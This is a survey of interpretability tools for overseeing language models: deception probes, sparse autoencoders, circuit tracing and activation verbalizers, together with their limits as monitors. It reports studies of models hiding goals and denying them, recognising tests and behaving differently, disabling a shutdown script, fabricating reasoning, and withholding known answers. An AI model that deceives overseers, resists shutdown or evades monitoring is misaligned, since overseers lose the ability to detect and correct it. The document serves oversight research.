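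Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest role-play. Adding characters who hide what they know improved the ranking, but mostly because the direction responded to the wording of a denial. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset. Among replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", some true and some false, the role-play directions did no better on Llama than random ones.

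They then built a direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, inserting the same denial after each question. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

Anyone evaluating a probe should test it with the wording held fixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, but the probe still distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence of a signal that no text monitor could have used.

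The training data can also make two properties impossible to tell apart. If a model is honest in every example, the true answer is always the answer it is about to give, so a "truth" probe may learn either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that probes trained this way scored near zero in deceptive contexts, meaning their rankings were almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, so the activations did contain the information.

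### Acted lies

Developers have few confirmed cases of a model deceiving them for its own ends, so they mostly train and test probes on lies they asked for. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that many of these lies may not be attempts to deceive anyone. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The benchmark would count this as a lie, but it is doubtful that the model was trying to fool anyone.

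A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty convincing it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without planning to mislead her.

Tests may be unrealistic in ways that models notice. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes on Llama 3.3 70B and found signs that it may recognise many deception prompts as tests. A probe that does well on such prompts could be detecting the model playing along with a test rather than real deception.

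Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. Cooney and colleagues had a model review another Liars' Bench dataset, and it disagreed with the label on 34% of the answers marked as lies. They tried to avoid these problems by training models that mention their secret in their written reasoning before denying it. This gives better evidence that the model is lying, but it favours secrets that models put into words, while a fallback is needed for the ones they don't.

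### More than one direction

A linear probe assumes that the property lies along one direction. Natarajan and colleagues tested this for deception on ten datasets. Apollo's original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. Picking the best instructions for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. On lies told under social pressure, for example, instructions about that kind of lie raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

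The researchers chose those instructions after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper bound. But probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So nearly every dataset has a linear direction that detects deception, but the direction differs between datasets. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and build a probe for each.

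Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with a single broad probe. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when they had used all their training data. On most of the larger models, linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of much more complex ones, which suggests that varied data matters more than a complicated classifier. Kimi K3 was an exception, where linear probes scored 0.89 and the complex ones 0.98.

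### Only what someone thought to look for

The biggest limitation of probes as a fallback is that someone has to think of a property before a probe can test for it. A person reading a chain of thought may come across a plan that nobody had imagined. A probe for cyber misuse won't show that a model is favouring one supplier, even if the activations clearly represent that preference.

Follow-up questions widen the search somewhat. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, so that many kinds of misconduct would lead to the same kind of lie. But broad questions produced too many false positives on the long tasks in a second test environment, so there they asked specifically about a hidden side task, which nobody would know to ask about in real use.

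A probe for lying can miss a hidden goal if auditors test the model only in settings where it doesn't act on that goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of those to free users, with whom the model behaved normally. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users, in which case its denials there would not be lies.

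A developer could run many probes at once, since each takes so little compute, but their false alarms add up. Fifty independent probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag about 40% of harmless transcripts. To keep the total near 1%, each probe would need a rate of about 0.02%, which requires a far stricter threshold than most of these studies use. Even a large set of probes would test only for things the developer had thought of.

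## Splitting activations into features and tracing circuits

A probe tests for a property that somebody chose in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require that choice. Researchers train it on many unlabeled activations, and it produces a dictionary of features, which may include some that nobody would have thought to look for. Researchers can then trace how the features influence one another, which partly explains how the model reached its answer. Much of the interpretability field spent years on this approach, with mixed results.

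### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength f for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

> f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)
>
> ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present with some positive strength. The dictionary has far more directions than the activation has numbers, to allow for superposition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers. Each of the model's 26 layers has its own SAE with 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984.

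With so many directions available, an SAE could rebuild any activation by using thousands of them at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the original. Training therefore adds a penalty for using features:

> loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilt the activation. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. In the Gemma study, about 100 features per layer were active on a typical token. On the Dallas prompt, the SAE would ideally give something like 8 × "Texas" + 5 × "capital city" + 3 × "unfinished sentence", plus many smaller terms.

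The L1 penalty also makes feature strengths too low. Suppose an activation lies exactly 10 units along one feature's direction. The strength f that minimises (10 − f)² + λf is 10 − λ/2, so with λ = 2 the SAE's value is 9 instead of 10. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) changes the design to reduce this kind of bias. Other designs drop the L1 penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero if its strength is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

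### Naming the features

Training produces feature directions without names, so someone has to work out what each one means. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, describe the usual automated method. A language model receives passages where the feature is strongly, moderately or weakly active, along with random passages where it is inactive, and writes a description of the feature. The model then uses that description to estimate how active the feature is on each of a set of unlabelled passages. The description's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

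A high average interpretability score can be misleading. An SAE could have thousands of interpretable features that each respond to one rare pair of words, and a few uninterpretable ones that are active nearly all the time and account for most of its reconstruction of the activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

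People make mistakes with labels too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied addition, where they could check a feature against every sum of two numbers below 100. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but from text examples alone they had thought it represented a sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be much worse among dozens of slightly different refusal features, which can't be checked this way.

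Features can also be narrower than the concept an auditor wants to detect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. An auditor who monitors only one "deception" feature could miss deception in contexts where a neighbouring feature is active instead.

### From features to a graph

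To explain how "Dallas" leads to "Austin", researchers have to connect features across layers. This is awkward with SAE features because a typical one combines many neurons in the feedforward block, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored an alternative called a transcoder, which takes a feedforward block's input and predicts the block's output through a small number of active features, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Researchers can replace the block with a transcoder and then calculate the effect of one feature on the next using multiplication and addition.

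Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. Their largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. They built an attribution graph for one output token as follows:

1. Replace the model's feedforward blocks with the transcoder. The result is called the replacement model.
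2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the replacement model's attention weights and scaling factors at the values the original used.
3. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true feedforward output, and add the difference back as an error term.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, prompt token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
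5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role, such as several that all concern Texas.

Step 4 is a single multiplication for each connection:

> contribution of s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The contributions to a target feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. If the "Texas" feature receives 6 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 2 from error terms, its input is 9, of which the graph leaves 2 unexplained.

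The error terms stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce. Without them, the replacement model is a poor copy of the original. On a smaller 18-layer test model, the replacement model using the best transcoder had the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although these excluded the easiest ones. With the error terms, the outputs match exactly on the prompt being studied. But an error term has no label and no inputs in the graph, so tracing backward stops when it reaches one.

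Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made a graph for the Dallas prompt that showed both the two-step path through "Texas" and a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". They then tested the two-step path in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital". When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". These tests are better evidence than the graph, which describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Haiku.

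### What a graph misses, and how long it takes to read

The Dallas prompt is one of the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs explained only a small part of the computation.

One reason is reconstruction error, which was 21.7% for Haiku's largest transcoder, leaving roughly a fifth of the variation in the feedforward outputs unexplained. These errors also compound along a path. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the most important inputs, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt.

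When the text is unusual, most of the nodes can be error terms. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled letters and erratic capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This limitation matters because attackers write odd text on purpose. The compressed shorthand in some newer models' reasoning might cause the same problem.

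A graph with few errors can still misrepresent the steps a model took. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose circuits were known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. If it holds up, these graphs are unreliable for counting the steps a model took without writing them down, which is one of the things an overseer would most like to know.

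Reading a graph takes skill and time. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. In its summary of the research, Anthropic puts the time at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

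Each graph covers one output token. At an hour per graph, reading the graphs for a 10,000-token chain of thought would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. An auditor therefore has to pick a few important tokens or have AI agents read most of the graphs. A single graph also doesn't give a general rule. In a joint report with other research groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen explain that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but can't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

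Because of these limits, a graph that shows no problem is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose graphs revealed a real problem a quarter of the time and never raised a false alarm. An auditor who began with a 10% suspicion and found nothing should then lower it only to about 7.7%. Nobody has measured how often graphs reveal real problems, so this example uses the share of prompts on which they gave insight as a stand-in. Lindsey and colleagues also expect that finding no problem would justify only a very modest drop in suspicion.

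Because step 2 fixes the attention weights, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but also leaves out why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct.

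### The harm pressure study

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, November 2025) directly examines attention in Haiku, which gives wrong answers when a prompt suggests that the user intends harm. The study appeared in a collection of early results from Anthropic researchers. It used 129 two-option questions, each paired with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Haiku answered all 129 correctly without these statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

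That is about what guessing would give. A model that always identified the correct answer and used it to pick the other one would score close to zero.

The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct. Haiku has a feature that is usually active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. This feature was weaker in the harmful context, but it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so the model generally still represented which answer was right.

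The second possibility was that the model retrieves the right answer and a later layer swaps it for a wrong one. An attention block has several heads, each with its own attention weights, and certain heads normally carry the correct option forward to where the model writes its answer. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended to the wrong option instead, which rules out a swap at the end.

The remaining explanation was interference with attention itself. A head computes a vector called a query from the current token and one called a key from each earlier token. The higher the score q · k, the more the head copies from that earlier token. If the activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

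> score ≈ Σ (strength of query feature i) × (strength of key feature j) × (interaction of i and j in this head)

Three pairs matter here:

| Feature at the current token | Feature at the answer option | Effect on attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Need a multiple-choice answer" | "Correct answer" | Strongly positive |
| "Refuse and redirect" | "Harm detection" | Strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs |
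| "Refuse and redirect" | "Correct answer" | Negligible |

Elsewhere, the "refuse and redirect" feature is active when the model responds to a harmful request by offering a safer alternative. Here it steers attention away from whatever looks harmful. Once the user has announced a bad purpose, that apparently tends to be the correct option, although the feature doesn't act on correctness itself. The push away from harm then roughly cancels the push towards the correct option, often leaving the wrong option slightly favored.

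To test this, the researchers suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. Changing only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers had the same effect. This narrower test is useful because suppressing a refusal feature everywhere might just make a model more compliant.

Weakening "harm detection" on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene at more layers, starting at an earlier one. They also found that parts of the activations not captured by their dictionary interact with the refusal feature in ways they don't yet understand.

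The study is good evidence that a model can contain an answer it doesn't output. Suppressing a refusal feature adds no facts about the questions, so the recovered answers must have come from information already in the network. Someone reading only the output would see a wrong letter and couldn't tell whether the model contained the right answer. An auditor could compare the "correct answer" feature with the model's actual choices to check, for example, whether it is underperforming on a test of dangerous knowledge. Researchers would first need to validate this comparison on other models and on questions without listed options.

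It is much weaker evidence of deliberate deception. Goel and colleagues looked for signs that the model reasons in several steps about how to withhold the answer. They found instead a conflict between two signals inside attention, and the near-chance score fits that conflict better than it fits a plan to mislead. The base model, which has had only pretraining, scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so later training must play a part. That training may have created the mechanism or only extended an existing one to new cases.

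### Losing to simple probes

The harm pressure study used features to work out an unknown mechanism, but SAEs have done worse when the target is known. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in the detector's training data. They expected SAEs to do well here, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

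An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with around 20 features fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

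In another test, the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, its performance fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE trained on chat data. On familiar test prompts, the drop was less than 0.003. The SAE therefore discarded some information about harmful intent, so an auditor can't dismiss the part of the activation it leaves out as noise.

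The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because inspecting their features led the researchers to fix problems in the data, which helped the linear probe too. For example, a feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this pattern and others like it. They don't know whether the SAEs failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single concept of that kind. Other groups had similarly disappointing results when they used SAEs for probing, steering and making models forget information, and Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and made basic research on them a lower priority.

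Researchers may also need learned dictionaries less than they thought. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave much better results than raw neurons. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits can be sparse in the neurons themselves, which fits Cammarata's argument that most neurons have one main function. If so, researchers could trace some circuits without training a dictionary, and avoid the errors it introduces.

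### Finding what nobody asked about

The best argument for continuing work on SAEs and transcoders is that they can reveal things researchers didn't know to look for. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Researchers could have found this with a probe for "rabbit" at the line break, but they would have had no reason to build one.

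In another of their cases, the method revealed a chain of thought that misrepresented how the model reached its answer. Given a target answer, Haiku worked backwards from it and made up an intermediate result that would lead there. The transcript read like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that the target answer had influenced the intermediate result.

Nanda likewise says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for generating hypotheses about an unexplained behaviour, but do worse than probes and steering when the researcher already knows the concept.

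SAEs can also be used to check other tools. A tool that describes activations in sentences may fill gaps with plausible guesses, whereas an SAE has no such tendency because it is trained only to reconstruct activations. If the sentence-writing tool reports that a model suspects a test, an auditor can look for a matching SAE feature and suppress it to see whether the behaviour changes. Agreement between the two tools is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent sources, since both read the same activations and a language model may have written the feature's label. If they disagree, the auditor has good reason to run more experiments before concluding that the model did anything wrong.

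### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

The disappointing SAE results were part of why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up full reverse-engineering as its main goal during 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced the change that December, explains that the team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but seemed unrealistic, as the error showed no sign of going away. Nobody knew what a smaller but still substantial error would allow them to do. The team learned far more from trying SAEs on specific tasks and comparing them with simpler methods.

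It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future systems and picks a *proxy task*, a related task with a measurable result on today's models. Examples include finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. Researchers first try the methods that take the least effort and develop new ones only when those fail.

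Better models made this practical, because they now show behaviours worth studying, such as recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team also wants work that would be useful within two to five years, because it takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI by then. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards a similar approach.

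*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply from the same month, disagrees. It argues that researchers are finding simpler and more rigorously tested circuits, and that really understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. The DeepMind team wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, judged by the same practical tests as everything else. That seems right for anyone who has to audit a model soon, because a measured error rate is far more useful to an auditor than a lower reconstruction error.

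However, the advice to start with simple methods depends on having readable text. In the team's own example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and saw that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied, and they never needed to look at its activations. If the model had left the conflict out of its written reasoning, they would have needed another source of hypotheses, which is what SAEs are most useful for.

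## Translating activations into sentences

Lenses and sparse autoencoders both produce lists, and an auditor still has to work out how the items on a list fit together. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as part of its input and describes it, or answers questions about it, in ordinary sentences. For the Dallas prompt, it might write "a question about the capital of Texas". This makes it very easy to use, but an auditor can also trust it too soon, because a language model can write a plausible sentence whether or not the activation supports it.

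### Pasting an activation into another prompt

The simplest version needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general recipe:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the activation at one token and layer.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder in it, such as "cat → cat; blue → blue; ?".
3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's activation with the recorded one.
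4. Let the model continue the text.

The pattern in the second prompt leads the model to name whatever the placeholder now represents. A prompt like "Tell me facts about X" brings out other information. The logit lens is a special case in which the recorded activation goes straight to the last layer.

The researchers took activations from successive layers of a model as it processed the last word of "Alexander the Great". Pasting in these activations produced first "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression", and finally Alexander. In a separate test on twelve kinds of fact, the method did significantly better than trained probes on six and about as well on five, although it used no labelled examples.

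The second prompt contains nothing from the first, so anything specific to the first prompt must have come through the activation. But the layers after the paste keep computing, so if the activation represents Texas and the second prompt asks for a capital, the model may work out "Austin" only during the second run. The output therefore shows what a model can derive from the activation, which may include information the activation didn't contain.

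### Models that report on themselves

Pasting works only because models have some ability to put their own activations into words. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability directly by telling a model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asking whether it noticed one. To make one such injection, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and added the difference to its activations while it answered. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

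At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported an injected thought. They also reported real injections immediately, before the added vector had affected their text enough for them to infer the concept from it. Other details in a reply, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may still be invented.

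Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often made one up. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on this task and raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 85%. Because an overseer can't rely on what untrained models report, most recent work trains a copy of the model to read the activations.

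### Training on questions with known answers

Training requires examples that pair an activation with a correct description, but there is no existing set of correct descriptions. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) get around this by deciding in advance what the description should say. They give a model an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", and then ask it something unrelated, such as the colour of the sky. OpenAI's o1-preview writes questions and answers about the instruction, for example that the assistant will speak like a pirate. A copy of the first model then learns to answer those questions from the original's activations.

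The copy could simply read the word "pirate" from the activations of the instruction itself. Pan and colleagues therefore often hide those activations and provide only the ones from the question about the sky. These still contain some information about the instruction, because attention copied it there.

The dataset had 16,732 examples. In one test, a hidden instruction told a model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The reader was given only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 was given the whole visible conversation. The reader identified the scientist more often, by 18.7 percentage points. On an easier list that included fictional characters and politicians, its lead was 2.7 points. This shows that the activations contained information missing from the visible text, although an overseer who could see the hidden instruction, as a developer usually can, would have learned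 nothing new.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their reader on about a million examples of three kinds. They reused the questions about hidden instructions. They turned seven existing labelled datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also had the reader predict up to 20 words just before or after the activations it received. This last task needs no labels because the text supplies the answers, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

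An activation oracle also receives its input differently. If v is the activation to read and h is the placeholder's own activation after an early layer, the oracle continues from

> h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so one oracle can read activations from several layers, or the difference between two models' activations. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten GPU-hours.

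The researchers tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that follow hidden instructions written in an encoding called base64, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that only prompts the model did better than the oracle.

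Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrong, and answer even when they have little evidence, because they were never trained to express doubt. An oracle's failure to mention a concept can mislead too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

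Both kinds of reader learn from known answers, so they have to generalise well beyond their training to detect a plan that nobody asked for.

### The round trip

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that replaces the answer key with a test of reconstruction. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a short text. The reconstructor R sees only that text and tries to rebuild h:

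> h → V → text → R → ĥ
>
> loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

If the description leaves out something that affects the activation, the reconstructor will usually miss by more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

> FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15. Its FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing h̄.

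The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, which is usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. It reads the description, and a learned matrix turns its activation at the last token into ĥ.

A fresh copy of a model responds with nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never seen one there. Training therefore uses summaries as a warm start. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activation from the summary. This typically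 gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Opus 4.5 had the text but not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what the network represents. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases into the verbalizer. The verbalizer also keeps the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings through the rest of training.

Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries with the round trip:

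1. Take a batch of activations from a large collection of text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description.
4. Make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave a smaller error, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it samples words, and the usual gradient calculation can't pass through a sampled word. A penalty discourages it from straying far from how it wrote before. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs the team evaluated.

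This stage uses no human labels, so the verbalizer can train on any text, and the researchers don't have to choose what it should look for.

### Why a good score doesn't make a description true

The loss has no term for whether the text is true, or even whether it is English. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "California" whenever the activation represented Texas, and "Texas" whenever it represented California. If the reconstructor undid the swap, the FVE would be the same, but every reader would be wrong about which state the activation represented. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that, in general, the score doesn't depend on which words carry which meanings, so no reconstruction score can guarantee what a person will learn from the text.

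Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers initialised an NLA to produce implausible claims. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as the standard version, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Initialisation therefore strongly influences the content of the descriptions, and reconstruction does little to correct that influence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected that training could go wrong in two ways. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy out the original text. Some early runs without a warm start did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Descriptions also sometimes quote the text word for word, but the verbalizer can't copy everything because many of the texts are longer than the description can be. The researchers think either failure could still appear with enough training.

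A description can also be partly right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the round trip with interventions, which test what an activation does in the network by changing it and observing the model's behavior. In a round trip, one clause may be enough to identify the activation, while another clause, about the role it plays, adds nothing to the reconstruction. For example, "Text about Texas geography, and the model suspects a trick question" might reconstruct the activation well because of its first half alone.

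### What improved during training

The loss can't show whether descriptions are informative, so the researchers tested them on five tasks where they knew something the activation should contain. One task checked whether descriptions revealed a user's traits. Scores rose during training for NLAs on three models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only a little. On a classification task, the Opus NLA's score rose from 83% after the warm start to 86%. The researchers suggest that information missing from a description may also be absent from the activation, or may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

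FVE is a poor guide for comparing models. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best results on four of the five tasks. The team notes that a language model reading the original text would probably do very well on all five. The tests are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that using an NLA is better than reading the text.

To look for private codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes should have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order, but they caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow over training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, as expected, because it removes content.

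Tests with known answers would reveal a swap of Texas and California, but these rewrites wouldn't, since a paraphrase of "California" still means California. Denamganaï also checked for private conventions by comparing an NLA's own reconstructor with one that had never trained with its verbalizer. On an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the NLA's own. On one for Gemma 3 12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did somewhat better, so private conventions may have developed there.

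As reinforcement learning continued, the quality of the prose declined steadily because nothing rewarded good writing. The verbalizers also made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat even as their descriptions became more informative.

Other teams have found worse trends on open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the standard recipe, descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained more and more unsupported details. This may not conflict with the earlier finding, because the models and measures differ. The paper proposes training on whole distributions of possible activations instead of single ones, which slowed the growth of confabulation while keeping the gains in usefulness.

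Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a direct reward for accuracy. A language model acting as a judge compared each description with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. After 50 extra training steps, the checkable claims were substantially more accurate. Using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so the researchers now add it only at the end. The judge can check only claims about the text, and it is unclear how much the extra training improves claims about what the model under study is thinking.

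They also found that long training can make an NLA worse for auditing. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to answer maths problems immediately with a number, so any working took place in its activations. A judge checked whether the description mentioned a technique that could plausibly have produced the answer. Scores improved during the first 100 steps and later declined, although reconstruction kept getting better. The verbalizer probably drops details of a calculation because they contribute little to rebuilding the activation. An overseer who needs to follow unwritten calculations would want those details, so they should choose when to stop training by a test like this one instead of by FVE.

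### Themes, repetition and single claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the false claims by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and compared them with the text. One passage was about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty:

| Kind of claim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Theme | The content concerns Joseon dynasty records |
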